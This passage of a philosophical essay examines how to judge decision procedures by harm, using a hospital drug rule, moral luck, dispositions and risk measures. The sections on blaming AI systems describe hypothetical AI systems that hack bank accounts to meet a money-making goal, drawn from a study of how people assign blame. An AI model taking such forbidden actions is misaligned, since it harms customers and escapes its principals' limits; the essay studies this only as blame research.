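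According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral assessments include judgments of character, states of affairs, actions and responsibility, and the Control Principle may apply to some of these but not others. The principle is most plausible for blame, which implies that a person deserves a certain response. Calling a brake defective implies that it will fail under certain conditions, not that it deserves to be replaced.

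Even a classification that disadvantages someone need not be a judgment about what they deserve. A blood bank turns away a donor with hepatitis however he caught it, without accusing him of anything. But words like "dangerous" can be used both to classify and to blame. If a hospital calls a surgeon's technique dangerous and then uses that label to decide whether she deserves a penalty, her control over the technique matters.

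### The luck that remains

Under the expected-harm and possible-harm definitions, we judge a procedure by what it would do. The verdict on the hospital's rule therefore doesn't depend on whether a nurse reached one patient in time, which is resultant luck, or on whether a patient with the deficiency ever came, which is circumstantial luck. This holds only if we judge every hospital's rule against the same situations.

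Constitutive luck can still affect how good a procedure is. Suppose a committee writes "test for the deficiency, and give D only to patients without it", but the copy printed for one hospital says only "give D". That hospital now has a worse rule than its neighbours because of a misprint. We should still call the rule bad, because following it will kill patients with the deficiency, whatever the rule's origin.

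Nagel feared that if we set aside everything about people that depends on luck, what we can judge would shrink to an "extensionless point". This is a serious worry about blaming people, but we can't treat a rule unfairly, so we have no similar reason to set aside its design when we judge it.

The origins of a procedure do matter when we judge the people involved. Whether the hospital's doctors are to blame depends partly on whether they could have spotted the misprint. The question is harder when the procedure is somebody's own habit. A driver may speed up at amber lights because her father taught her to. On the expected-harm definition, the habit is bad if it causes enough danger. Her upbringing may be relevant to how much we should blame her for it, but neither matters to a passenger deciding whether to get into her car.

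### Driver's account of virtue and vice

Julia Driver's theory of character is the closest precedent in ethics for a harm-based definition. In *Uneasy Virtue*, Driver (2001) rejects Aristotle's view that virtue requires practical wisdom. Aristotle holds that someone who acts virtuously must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. Driver instead defines a moral virtue as a "character trait that produces more good ...", and a vice as one that systematically produces more bad than good.

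Good intentions therefore matter only because they usually lead to good results. Driver thinks some virtues even depend on ignorance, as modesty does when people underrate themselves. She also counts Huckleberry Finn's sympathy as a virtue. It stops him from turning in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, even though Huck believes he should.

In *Consequentialism and Virtue*, Hartman and Bronson set out the choices that defenders of a theory like this have to make, including whose consequences to count. For Driver, the effects of everyone's honesty help determine whether any one person's honesty is a virtue. Applied to the hospitals, this would mean judging the rule by its results everywhere it is used. If 100 hospitals each treat 500 patients, about 25 patients die on D, and those deaths count in the verdict at every hospital, including the 78 or so that have had none. This removes the differences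 in luck between the hospitals without any appeal to what would have happened, but it doesn't help with a rule that only one hospital uses.

The threshold for calling a trait a virtue is another choice. Driver requires the trait to produce more good than bad, and by that test "give D" looks like the equivalent of a virtue, since about 30,000 of the 50,000 patients would have died untreated and only 25 die on D. The standard drug would have saved those 25 as well, but Driver doesn't compare a trait with its alternatives. Ben Bradley proposes that a trait is a virtue if it has better consequences than the relevant alternatives. On his version, "give D" is a bad rule whenever those alternatives include giving the standard drug.

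Bradley's example is Horribleland, where disasters and monsters cause so much suffering that even the best trait can't produce a positive balance. Driver's test seems to imply that compassion isn't a virtue there. Hartman and Bronson reply that she already counts preventing harm as a good consequence. Driver says, for instance, that chastity was a virtue when it protected women from disaster, and stopped being one after birth control and paternity tests became available. This is a fair reading of Driver, but preventing harm means making things better than they would otherwise have been, so her theory needs a baseline too.

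A common objection to Driver concerns motives. She imagines a species called Mutors, whose children live twice as long if someone beats them at the age of exactly 5.57 years. A few Mutors intensely want to beat children of that age, and do it purely for enjoyment. Since the results are good, the trait is a moral virtue on her theory. Driver admits that this seems wrong, but she thinks our intuition comes from the human case, where cruelty nearly always does harm. Hartman (2015), in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*, thinks that having to explain the intuition away still counts against the theory. Whoever is right, the objection doesn't affect a harm-based definition applied to a written rule, because a rule has no motive.

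### Virtue by luck

Driver counts only consequences in the actual world, and critics object that this makes virtue a matter of luck. In one of Bradley's examples, a man called Lucky is the only malicious person in his world. He sneezes whenever he tries to insult someone, and birds fly into the path of his bullets. His malice never does any harm, so on Driver's account it isn't a vice. The account also implies that helpfulness isn't a virtue in a world where nobody ever needs help.

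Hartman and Bronson report two replies from Driver. The first is that a virtue must produce good systematically, so one fluke is not enough. The second is that luck is a "fact of life", and morality is no exception. She can accept this more easily than many philosophers because she agrees with David Hume that moral praise need not be limited to what people are responsible for. But she limits the role of luck in later work, arguing that two equally reckless drivers deserve the same blame, even though the one who kills a pedestrian commits the more serious wrong. So Driver herself separates some verdicts that depend on consequences from verdicts about what people deserve.

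Her first reply doesn't deal with Lucky, whose malice never does harm. The second does, but we then have to accept that Lucky's malice isn't a vice. Driver defends this by arguing that the purpose of such judgments is to learn how reliably people produce good, and that what happens in other possible worlds has little practical importance.

Hartman argues that this purpose counts against her. He imagines two racehorses, Thunder and Lightning, that have each won all five of their races. Thunder is slow in practice and won only because the leading horses fell every time. Lightning is faster than its rivals. Anyone betting on the next race should choose Lightning, although the records are identical. Hartman and Bradley therefore want to count consequences in nearby possible worlds as well, which would make Lucky's malice a vice.

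Driver objects with the example of Sally, whose high spirits do good because her mother raised her well. Her mother once narrowly escaped a truck. In nearby worlds where the truck hit her mother, Sally's high spirits are disruptive, but it would be odd to call them a vice in the actual world for that reason. Hartman answers that a well-raised Sally and a neglected one have different dispositions, even if we call both "high spirits". We can more easily tell whether a written rule is the same across cases, since we can keep its wording fixed and change only the patients.

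Driver also lets a trait's status vary with its context, which introduces another kind of luck. Jane Bennet, in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, sees only the good in people. This makes her pleasant company in rural England, but in Nazi Germany it would blind her to injustice. Hartman objects that Jane could then become a worse person just by travelling. This is a strange thing to say about a person, but it is normal for equipment to be good in one place and bad in another. Summer tyres, for example, work well in July but are dangerous on ice. A harm-based definition can treat the island hospital's rule like equipment, as long as anyone who calls the rule harmless specifies where it is harmless.

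### Arguments about blaming AI systems

Some decision procedures are AI systems, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to blame these systems as well as judge them. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that it does, though they claim only that we have some reason to blame such systems, which other reasons may outweigh. Their argument covers systems that represent how things are, have goals and act on both, and they assume that many existing systems meet this description.

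They ask what blame achieves between people and whether blaming a self-driving car that puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety could achieve the same. Blame probably couldn't give the car what it deserves, because it is hard to see how blame could hurt a car, and they doubt that hurting the guilty is good anyway. Blame could change the car's behaviour if engineers built it to learn from complaints. Even if the car couldn't learn, a pedestrian could protest that his safety matters and show bystanders which rules he cares about. People have similar reasons for condemning slaveholders who died long ago, and discussing what the slaveholders did can improve our own moral judgment. Blame can also take the form of withdrawing trust, as T. M. Scanlon suggests we do when we revoke a ferry company's licence after an accident.

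One objection is that it's unfair to blame a system that isn't blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges reply that this kind of unfairness depends on blame harming its target, so the objection fails if blame can't harm an AI system. This fits the explanation of why the brake's lack of control doesn't matter. But it also makes it hard to see how blaming the car differs from angrily calling it defective. A dead patient's family could protest against the rule "give D", and the hospital could stop trusting the rule, although it has no beliefs or goals. Altehenger and Menges might answer that the pedestrian is protesting against the car's own priorities, whereas the family is really protesting against the committee's. That answer works only if the car's priorities belong to it in a way that the rule's don't.

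Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents whom we can hold responsible, and argues that the AI systems that existed when she wrote were neither. In her view, they lacked mental states, so they couldn't act intentionally, and they also lacked moral understanding. She does think that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, even without consciousness. If she is right, existing systems don't meet Altehenger and Menges's starting condition, though protesting against what those systems do might still be useful.

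In practice, blaming the machine may also let its designer or manufacturer escape blame. Altehenger and Menges accept that this risk is sometimes a good reason to blame only the people. They add that sometimes no person is blameworthy, and that sometimes the victim needs support immediately while the real culprit is elsewhere.

### Whom people blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US to test how people assign causality and blame. Everyone read a story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, then rated each party on scales from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, and the system chose to do it by hacking. On average, they rated the system 80 for causing the loss and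 78 for blame, and the user 42 and 45.

The second experiment varied how much the AI system decided for itself, with just over 50 people reading each version. In the third, about 80 people read each of two versions with the roles reversed. The average ratings for blame were as follows:

| Story | AI system | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
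| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI tells the human to hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money and the human chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

Participants readily blamed an AI system for choosing to hack, but they blamed a human more for the same choice, with a blame rating of 94 for the human and 74 for the system. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI systems as less autonomous, and so less free to refuse an instruction. Earlier studies they review have mixed results. For example, people blamed driverless cars more than humans, but blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision about farming.

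The fourth experiment added a developer who had either ignored a warning from security tests or failed to run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer reduced the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI system. This is mildly reassuring if you worry that designers will escape blame, although the story told participants exactly what the developer had done wrong, and the public often won't know that.

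In the fifth experiment, the story divided the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's average blame was 28, compared with 50 in the second experiment, where the story described a single system. The two groups were recruited separately and differed in average age by about eight years, so the change in description may not explain the whole gap. But if the description explains much of the gap, blame is a poor measure of how dangerous a procedure is, because the accounts get hacked in both stories.

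The accounts were hacked in every story. Nobody rated a system that would have hacked them but never received the request, so the experiments don't show whether people would blame an AI system for what it would do.

### If AI systems can be blameworthy

If AI systems can't be blameworthy, the harm-based definitions need no change. "This program is bad" then works like "this brake is defective", and any blame falls on the people who built or used the program. If they had no way of knowing about the danger, the program is still bad, but nobody is to blame.

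If AI systems can be blameworthy, we need to judge a system's decision procedure separately from whether the system is to blame. Suppose two copies of a program would both hack bank accounts if they couldn't reach a profit target honestly. One copy gets an easy target and meets it. The other gets an impossible target and steals. On the expected-harm definition, the copies are equally bad. On the ordinary view of blame, only the second is to blame for a theft, though someone who agreed with Zimmerman would say they were equally blameworthy. We could also ask whether it is fair to blame either copy for dispositions its developers gave it, as we ask about people and their upbringing.

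A bank deciding whether to run the program doesn't need to answer these questions, because both copies are equally dangerous to its customers. A court deciding whether the first copy deserved punishment would need to answer them, and showing that the program was bad wouldn't be enough.

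## What makes it true that a procedure would cause harm

The copy of the program with the easy target has stolen nothing, so to call it dangerous is to make a claim about a theft that may never happen. The expected-harm and possible-harm definitions both rely on such claims, so it matters what could make the claims true.

The claim that the hospital's rule would cause harm has two parts. The first is that a patient with the deficiency would get drug D, which depends on the rule and on whoever carries it out. The second is that D would kill her, which depends on her body, the drug and the care she gets.

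### Programs and chance

Suppose the hospital leaves its prescribing to a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. The program takes a patient's age, weight and diagnosis, and outputs a drug. Its code determines an answer for every combination of the three, including combinations that no patient has ever had, and anyone can find the answer by entering an invented patient. If the computer works properly, "it would prescribe D" is no more mysterious than "a calculator would show 56 if you entered 7 × 8". If the program also learns from earlier cases, we have to specify which patients came before.

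A randomised program might give D to 90% of patients and the standard drug to the rest. If it chooses using numbers generated from a starting value, that value determines each choice, so the program is deterministic. But if it relies on a truly random physical process, the code fixes only the probabilities. Hájek argues in *Minkish dispositions* that in such cases it is false that the likelier result would happen. If a glass has a 90% chance of breaking if struck, it might survive, so it isn't true that it would break.

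Some philosophers disagree because they accept conditional excluded middle, the principle that in any imagined situation a thing either would happen or would not, even if nobody can find out which. Robert Stalnaker defends the principle and David Lewis rejects it. Hájek replies by supposing that someone does strike the glass and it survives by luck. Then it is plainly false that the glass would break if struck, although it was fragile all along.

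His point applies to the outcome as well as the choice. If chance alone determines which deficient patients die on D, it isn't true of any deficient patient that D would kill her. Read literally, the possible-harm definition would then imply that there is no situation in which the rule would cause a death, which can't be right when the drug kills half of the deficient patients. The definition needs to include situations in which the procedure would create a large enough chance of harm, and to specify how large. The expected-harm definition doesn't need this repair, because under it each deficient patient can count as half a death.

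### Free choices

The doctors who carry out the hospital's rule can refuse to do so. Adams (1977) argues in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* that claims about what someone would freely have done can't be true. His example is a biblical story in which David, who is staying in the city of Keilah, asks God whether Saul will besiege the city and whether its people will hand David over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither event happens. Sixteenth-century Jesuit theologians took the story to show that God knows what any free person would do in any situation, which they called middle knowledge.

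Adams doubts that there is a fact about what Saul would freely have done. No siege took place, so the claim that Saul would have besieged the city can't be true by corresponding to one. Logic doesn't guarantee the claim. Causal laws could, but then Saul's choice wouldn't have been free in the Jesuits' sense, which requires that nothing determine it. A free person can also change his mind or act out of character, so Adams concludes that Saul's actual character and intentions support only the claim that he would probably have besieged the city, which is "enough for David to act on, if he is prudent".

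The Jesuit Francisco Suárez objected to this retreat. He thought that "Saul would probably do it" just means that "Saul would do it" is probably true, in which case Adams can't accept one and reject the other. Adams replies that he instead means that if David had stayed, there would definitely have been facts about Saul that made a siege likely.

Adams has more trouble explaining our confidence about what people would do in everyday cases. Alvin Plantinga imagines a mayor who takes a bribe of $35,000 and who would surely have taken $36,000. Adams agrees, but says this is true partly because the mayor did take a bribe and a larger offer wouldn't have made him less likely to. That explanation isn't available for Saul, who didn't carry out a siege. Adams finds it harder to explain the case of a butcher who, we all assume, would have sold him a pound of ground beef if he had asked. Either there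 was a tiny chance that the butcher would have refused, or the butcher's character would have causally determined the sale. Adams admits he isn't entirely content with either answer.

Other replies concern the burden of proof. Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, says that Adams hasn't shown such claims to be necessarily false. *Middle Knowledge, Truth Makers* adds that the objection depends on a theory of how truth relates to reality, which the objectors have yet to state and defend. Both points are fair, but neither explains what makes the claim about Saul true. It might also be a mistake to look for truth in such claims. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, starts from the view that when we make an "if" statement, we suppose one thing and judge, with more or less confidence, whether another follows, rather than assert that a proposition is true. She asks whether this view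 extends to claims about what would have happened.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have used doubts like Adams's against Zimmerman's view that people can be responsible because of what they would have done. *Irrelevant alternatives and Frankfurt counterfactuals* (Nelkin, 2004) raises a narrower doubt about whether there are clear truth conditions for the claim that someone whose choices are determined wouldn't have acted differently even if they could have. To assess that claim, we seem to have to imagine a world with different laws of nature, where the person's choices aren't determined. We can ask what a hospital would prescribe without imagining different laws.

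Adams's objection doesn't apply to a deterministic program, since he allows that such claims can hold when a strict causal law connects their two parts. It does apply to a program that uses real chance, but there we can give "would probably" an exact probability and calculate with it. The hospital's doctors are in between. If they follow the rule 98% of the time and otherwise give the standard drug, a deficient patient's risk of dying is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. The hospital needs only that figure to choose a policy. There may be no answer to whether one particular doctor would have followed the rule on a day when no deficient patient came.

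### Finks, masks and mimics

Even a definite answer about what would happen can be a poor guide to whether a procedure is dangerous. Philosophers learned this by studying dispositions such as fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with the simple conditional analysis, which holds that an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. On this analysis, a fragile glass is one that would break if someone struck it.

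In the hospital case, we can define the response as endangering a patient, which means giving her D when it has a 50% risk of killing her, whether or not she survives. The analysis then implies that the rule is disposed to endanger deficient patients if and only if it would endanger a deficient patient if one came to the hospital.

C. B. Martin's counterexample is a live electrical wire attached to a device called a fink, which senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire dead before it does. The wire is live, meaning it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but it wouldn't conduct if one touched it. Similarly, suppose an administrator at the hospital sees each new patient's medical history and would change the rule to "give the standard drug" as soon as a deficient patient appeared. No deficient patient would ever get D, so the analysis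 implies that today's rule isn't disposed to endanger anyone, even though the same rule kills people at other hospitals.

The device can also do the opposite, making a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Similarly, an administrator who had misread the research might replace a safe rule with "give D" whenever a deficient patient arrived. The analysis then implies that the safe rule is dangerous even before it is replaced.

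A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition, as packing material does when it protects a fragile glass. Suppose a pharmacist intercepts every dangerous prescription. When a deficient patient comes, the rule stays the same and the doctor prescribes D as usual, but the patient never receives it. The simple analysis again implies that the rule isn't disposed to endanger her.

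A mimic is a case in which something lacks a disposition but behaves as if it had it. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man within earshot hates styrofoam and would come and tear the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a hospital might have a rule of giving every patient the standard drug, which is harmless, while a saboteur waits to poison any dose meant for a deficient patient. If such a patient came, she would die, and the prescription would be one of the causes, but the rule itself isn't dangerous.

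Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis and accept its implication that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. They say it is only disposed to break when struck without its packing. In the same way, we could say that while the pharmacist is there, the rule isn't disposed to endanger patients, only to endanger them in her absence. This is consistent, and it still gives a warning to anyone thinking of dismissing her. But it means the hospital could make "give D" a different kind of rule by hiring someone, without changing its wording.

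We could also add "under standard conditions" to the analysis. Critics reply that unless we specify those conditions, the claim amounts to "the glass would break unless it didn't". The hospital case raises a further problem, because if the pharmacist checks every prescription, her checking is one of the standard conditions.

### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis held that a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties and the laws of nature. Two wires with the same internal structure therefore have the same dispositions, even if only one has a fink attached. He proposed that an object is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus occurred and the object kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response.

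For the hospital's rule, B is the instruction to give D. We suppose that a patient with the deficiency comes in and that the instruction stays in force until the doctor has treated her. She would then get D because of the instruction, so the rule is disposed to endanger her, even though the administrator would in fact have changed it in time. With this revision, the simple analysis can handle finks.

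Lewis added that B must be the whole of the object's own contribution to the response. Suppose the rule is "give the drug on today's list", and the list names the standard drug but would switch to D if a deficient patient arrived. The instruction to follow the list would stay in force and would help to cause the harm, so without Lewis's addition the rule would already count as dangerous. His addition prevents this because the harm also depends on the list naming D, which it currently doesn't.

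The reformed analysis does less for masks and mimics. The pharmacist doesn't change the rule, so supposing that the rule stays in force changes nothing, and the patient still doesn't get D. The saboteur doesn't change the rule at his hospital either, and its instruction to give the standard drug remains one of the causes of the patient's death. Lewis's answer to the mimic is that fragile things break through a direct and standard process, and a process that depends on a passer-by's hatred of styrofoam isn't direct and standard. For masks, he suggested specifying the stimulus more exactly, as striking without packing material. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this fits badly with his view that internally identical things are disposed alike. If the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, its dispositions differ from those of an identical glass on a shelf.

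Hájek adds that chance causes trouble for Lewis too. If someone strikes a fragile glass and it survives by luck, no property of the glass and the striking together caused it to break, so the reformed analysis implies that the glass wasn't disposed to break. So it helps to treat the risk, not the death, as the response when applying Lewis's analysis to D.

### A sturdy block and a fragile glass

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman think that making the stimulus more exact is the wrong approach. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, describes their two main cases. One is a sturdy concrete block with a single weak spot. If someone drops it on a certain corner with exactly the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it. The other is a delicate crystal glass that breaks in every kind of fall except one.

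Manley and Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus if and only if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the specific cases in which the stimulus occurs. A fragile object therefore needn't break in every case, and breaking in one exact case isn't enough to make an object fragile. If we instead defined fragility by one exact drop, from one metre onto a surface of a specified hardness, the block would count as fragile if that drop happened to break it, and the glass wouldn't if it happened to survive.

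This also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, because the more fragile glass would break in more cases. And it deals with many masks, such as packing material, which is present in only a few of the cases where someone might strike a glass. Similarly, if most hospitals have no pharmacist who intercepts prescriptions, "give D" would endanger a deficient patient in most of the cases where she might encounter it.

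*Multi-track dispositions* (Vetter 2013) makes a related argument about fragility. Fragile things break when people hit, drop or sing at them, and no single "if" statement covers all of these cases. "It would break if someone hit it with a hammer" leaves out the other ways of breaking. "It would break if it came under stress" can be false of a fragile vase, because the most likely stress might be a harmless change of temperature. Similarly, a prescribing rule can harm different patients for different reasons, so testing it on one kind of patient won't settle whether it is dangerous.

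Under the possible-harm definition, the block and the glass are alike, because each would break in some drop. Manley and Wasserman's proposal distinguishes them, but it is less clear which one the hospital's rule resembles. The rule endangers every deficient patient who takes D, like a glass that breaks however it falls, but that is only one in 1,000 of all patients with the infection, which makes the rule more like a block with a weak spot. We can call the block sturdy and still call the rule bad, because a death matters more than a broken block and the standard drug would prevent the death.

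Manley and Wasserman let the context decide what proportion is suitable. They would say that Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening if he does so on about a third of evenings. Vetter objects that "suitable" then has very little content. A glass might count as disposed to break when dropped if it breaks in 70% of cases, and as disposed to break in any situation if it breaks in under 1%, since most of the time it is safe in a cupboard. There are also infinitely many possible cases, so we can't speak of proportions without some way of weighting them.

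### A 99% chance of breaking

Vetter's main objection concerns an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however someone drops it. On the usual theory, it would break in a given kind of fall only if it breaks in all the closest possible worlds where that fall happens. But however exactly we describe the fall, the object survives by luck in one of those worlds. The proportion of kinds of fall in which it would break is therefore zero, which leads to the absurd conclusion that the object isn't fragile.

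She proposes that a case should be a possible world with its complete history, centred on the object at a certain time. Each case then includes what happens after the fall, so we no longer have to ask whether the object *would* break in it. The object breaks in about 99% of cases and survives in the rest.

Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would break" with "would probably break". Vetter objects that this requires two thresholds, one for how probable the breaking must be and another for how many cases must meet that standard. She also thinks the new wording may describe a disposition to have a high chance of breaking rather than a disposition to break.

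The hospital case gives a further reason to prefer her amendment. Suppose chance alone determines which deficient patients die on D, and that another drug, E, kills 5% of them, also by chance. It isn't true of any patient that she would probably die on D, where her risk is exactly 50%, or on E, where it is 5%. Under the "would probably" version, then, neither drug has any deadly cases. If we instead count whole worlds and weight them by their chances, patients die in half the cases with D and in one in 20 with E. The figure for D is also half if a hidden gene, carried by half of deficient patients, determines who dies. This is close to the expected-harm definition, because the proportion of cases that end in death equals the average number of deaths per patient.

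### Where the procedure ends

When we described the pharmacist as a mask, we assumed that she was outside the procedure. If the procedure is everything the hospital does between diagnosis and treatment, she is part of it, and a deficient patient who comes to the hospital is in no danger from D. The verdict changes in the same way for the other two cases.

| Case | The written rule | The rule together with the person who interferes |
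|---|---|---|
| An administrator would replace "give D" in time | Dangerous | Safe |
| A pharmacist intercepts every dangerous prescription | Dangerous | Safe |
| A saboteur would poison the standard drug | Safe | Dangerous |

Philosophers also disagree about whether an ordinary object's dispositions can depend on its surroundings. Sydney Shoemaker observed that his key would lose its disposition to open his front door if someone changed the lock, although the key itself would stay the same. One reply is that the key is only disposed to open locks of a certain type, and would still be after the change. Jennifer McKitrick thinks this reply fails, and gives vulnerability and visibility as other examples of dispositions that depend on a thing's surroundings. Hájek points out that a match is disposed to light in his kitchen but not in a vacuum. He suggests including the environment in the description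 of the stimulus, or attributing the disposition to the object and its environment together.

If we do the same with procedures, much of the disagreement about masks goes away. Lewis, Choi and Gundersen could all agree that a deficient patient would get D at a hospital with no pharmacist and wouldn't get it at this one. They would still disagree about which of these facts we should mean when we say the rule is "disposed" to endanger her.

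Which boundary to use depends on what somebody is deciding. A patient choosing where to be treated should judge the whole hospital, including the pharmacist. Another hospital that wants to copy the rule should judge the rule without her, unless it plans to hire a pharmacist who does the same job.

Someone could abuse this freedom by drawing the procedure's boundary too widely or too narrowly. Who comes for treatment is part of the situation, not the procedure. If a defender of D could count the absence of deficient people nearby as part of the procedure, no rule would be dangerous where it happened to do no harm. In the rule "test for the deficiency, and give D only to patients without it", the test is one of the steps that determine the choice, so it belongs to the procedure if anything does. A critic who excluded it could say that the rule is dangerous because it contains the instruction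 to give D, and that the test merely masks the danger. By that reasoning, almost any careful procedure would count as a dangerous one whose precautions merely mask the danger.

It is harder to say whether the pharmacist is part of the procedure, since she acts after the doctor has chosen and could leave without anyone changing the rule. If we count her, we have to count only the protection she actually provides. Suppose she catches every dangerous prescription but works only five days a week, nobody replaces her on the other two, and patients are equally likely to come on any day. The average harm is then 0.0005 × 2/7, or one death in 7,000 patients, which is better than one in 2,000 but still worse than the standard drug.

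## Which situations count, and how much

The figure of one death in 7,000 patients assumes that one patient in 1,000 has the enzyme deficiency. If one in 20 had it, the same hospital with the same part-time pharmacist would lose about one patient in 140. A procedure's average harm depends on the patients as well as the procedure, so the expected-harm definition has to specify which patients it averages over.

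### Three inputs

Written out in full, the formula for average harm is:

H(π, b, p) = Σ p(s) × h(π, b, s)

Here π is the procedure, b is the baseline and p is the distribution, whose weights add up to 1. The term h(π, b, s) is the average harm of the procedure's choice in situation s, compared with the baseline.

When we compare D with the standard drug, h is 0.5 for a deficient patient and 0 for everyone else. If q is the share of patients with the deficiency, H is 0.5q. With one deficient patient in 1,000, H is 0.0005, as before. With one in 20, H is 0.025, which means an average of 12.5 deaths among a hospital's 500 patients. If the baseline is no treatment and we count only losses, the 0.025 falls to 0.01.

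Sometimes the distribution affects only how bad a rule is. As described so far, D never does better than the standard drug and does worse for deficient patients, so it is the worse rule under any distribution that includes them. But suppose one patient in 10,000 has an allergy that makes the standard drug fatal, and can take D safely. D is then the better rule wherever fewer than one patient in 5,000 is deficient, so the island hospital should use it and most mainland hospitals shouldn't.

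### Where the weights come from

The table shows what several distributions imply for D, compared with the standard drug and leaving out the allergy.

| Distribution | Share of patients with the deficiency | Expected deaths per patient |
|---|---|---|
| The record of a hospital that has had no deficient patient | 0 | 0 |
| A forecast for a typical region | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| A forecast for a region where the deficiency is common | 1 in 20 | 0.025 |
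| A test set of 200 cases, 20 of them deficient | 1 in 10 | 0.05 |
| All reasonably foreseeable use | Not fixed | Between 0 and 0.5 |
| Every possible situation | Not fixed | Between 0 and 0.5 |

The past record is the only one of these that requires no judgment about the future, but it has the faults of the realised-harm definition. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a rule would naturally use a forecast of actual use. The forecast has to cover a stated period because the patients may change. If the hospital opens a clinic in a region where the deficiency is common, its rule gets worse even though the rule itself hasn't changed.

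A forecast also tends to leave out unplanned uses, such as a nurse giving D for the wrong infection or a patient passing leftover pills to a cousin. Judging a rule by all reasonably foreseeable use includes such cases even if they are unlikely. But foreseeability only determines which cases to include. Someone still has to decide how much the cousin counts compared with the patients, or else apply the possible-harm definition, which ignores weights.

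The people who build a test set choose its weights, and they often include many rare cases because an ordinary sample would contain too few. The test set in the table makes D look 100 times deadlier than the forecast for a typical region does. This is fine as long as nobody reads the test's average as a forecast. A reader can recover the forecast of 0.0005 by multiplying the result for deficient patients, 0.5, by the share of real patients who are deficient, 0.001. That correction works only for the kinds of patient the testers thought to include.

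### Counting kinds of situation

If the range is every possible situation, there are no frequencies to use as weights. Counting the kinds of situation in which a procedure is dangerous gives different answers for the same patients, depending on how we sort them. If we sort patients only into deficient and not deficient, D is dangerous for one kind in two. If we also sort the patients with normal enzymes into eight blood groups, D is dangerous for one kind in nine. If we instead sort the deficient patients by nine different mutations and leave everyone else together, D is dangerous for nine kinds in ten.

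Weights don't have this problem. If one patient in 1,000 is deficient and we divide the deficient patients into nine groups by mutation, the nine weights still add up to 0.001 and the average harm stays the same. The weights have to come from evidence about how often each kind of patient turns up, or from a decision about how much each kind should matter, because we can't get them from the list of kinds.

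Manley and Wasserman's "suitable proportion" of cases has the same difficulty, and it also depends on which cases we count. D kills half of deficient patients but only one in 2,000 patients with the infection. If one resident in 100 catches the infection each year, D kills one resident in 200,000. Vetter suggests treating all dispositions alike by counting every situation an object could be in, whether or not anyone drops it. To count as fragile, the object would then need to break in only a small proportion of those situations. She admits that this makes it harder to explain what it is to be disposed to sneeze near flowers.

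For procedures, a common denominator such as deaths per resident would help a health ministry compare D with a dangerous road junction. It would also make the rule for a very rare disease look safe even if following it killed everyone who had the disease. A newly diagnosed patient needs to know what happens to patients with that disease, preferably patients like her.

### Average, threshold, worst case and tail

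Even after the weights are settled, averaging is only one way to combine the cases. Suppose rule A kills one person in one situation out of 1,000, and rule B kills 1,000 people in one situation out of a million. Neither rule does harm in any other situation.

| Measure | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of situations with any deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
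| Deaths in the worst case | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average deaths in the worst 0.01% of situations | 1 | 10 |

The two rules are equally bad when measured by the average. B looks 1,000 times safer when measured by the share of situations above a threshold, here any death, because that share doesn't reflect how far above the threshold each situation is. This measure is reasonable when all the harms are about the same size. D'Alessandro's test for catastrophic AI systems is also a threshold measure, but its threshold is so high that only extreme harms count.

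Judged by the worst case, B looks 1,000 times worse than A, and it would even if its disaster occurred once in a trillion situations. The last measure in the table is a compromise, which financial regulators use under the name "expected shortfall". We choose a fraction, such as the worst 0.01% of situations, and average the harm in those alone. Out of a million situations, that is 100, and B kills 1,000 people in one of them, an average of ten deaths per situation. The result depends on the fraction chosen. In the worst 0.1% of situations, A and B tie at an average of one death, while in the worst millionth B's average is 1,000.

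D's average risk of death is 0.0005, and its worst-case risk is 0.5. In the worst 1% of cases, one patient in ten is deficient, so the tail average is 0.05. A limit of one death in 1,000 patients would allow D if applied to the average, but forbid it if applied to the worst case or the tail average.

Many people would say that B is worse because it wipes out a whole village at once. They can still use averages if they count 1,000 deaths together as more than 1,000 times as bad as one death. The average will then rank B below A. This has the advantage of making them say how much worse they think B is.

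Another reason to look at the worst case or the tail is that B's average depends on an estimate that could easily be wrong. After a million uses, rule A will have killed about 1,000 people, so everyone will know roughly how dangerous it is. Rule B will still have a 37% chance of having killed nobody. If its disaster is ten times as likely as the engineers think, its average is ten times as high. Someone who accepts averages in principle may sensibly want extra protection against that mistake.

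### Objectives that look only at outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove three theorems about what can happen when the distribution changes in ways that affect which outcomes follow from each action. In the terms used here, these are changes in hidden facts about the patients, such as who reacts badly to which drug.

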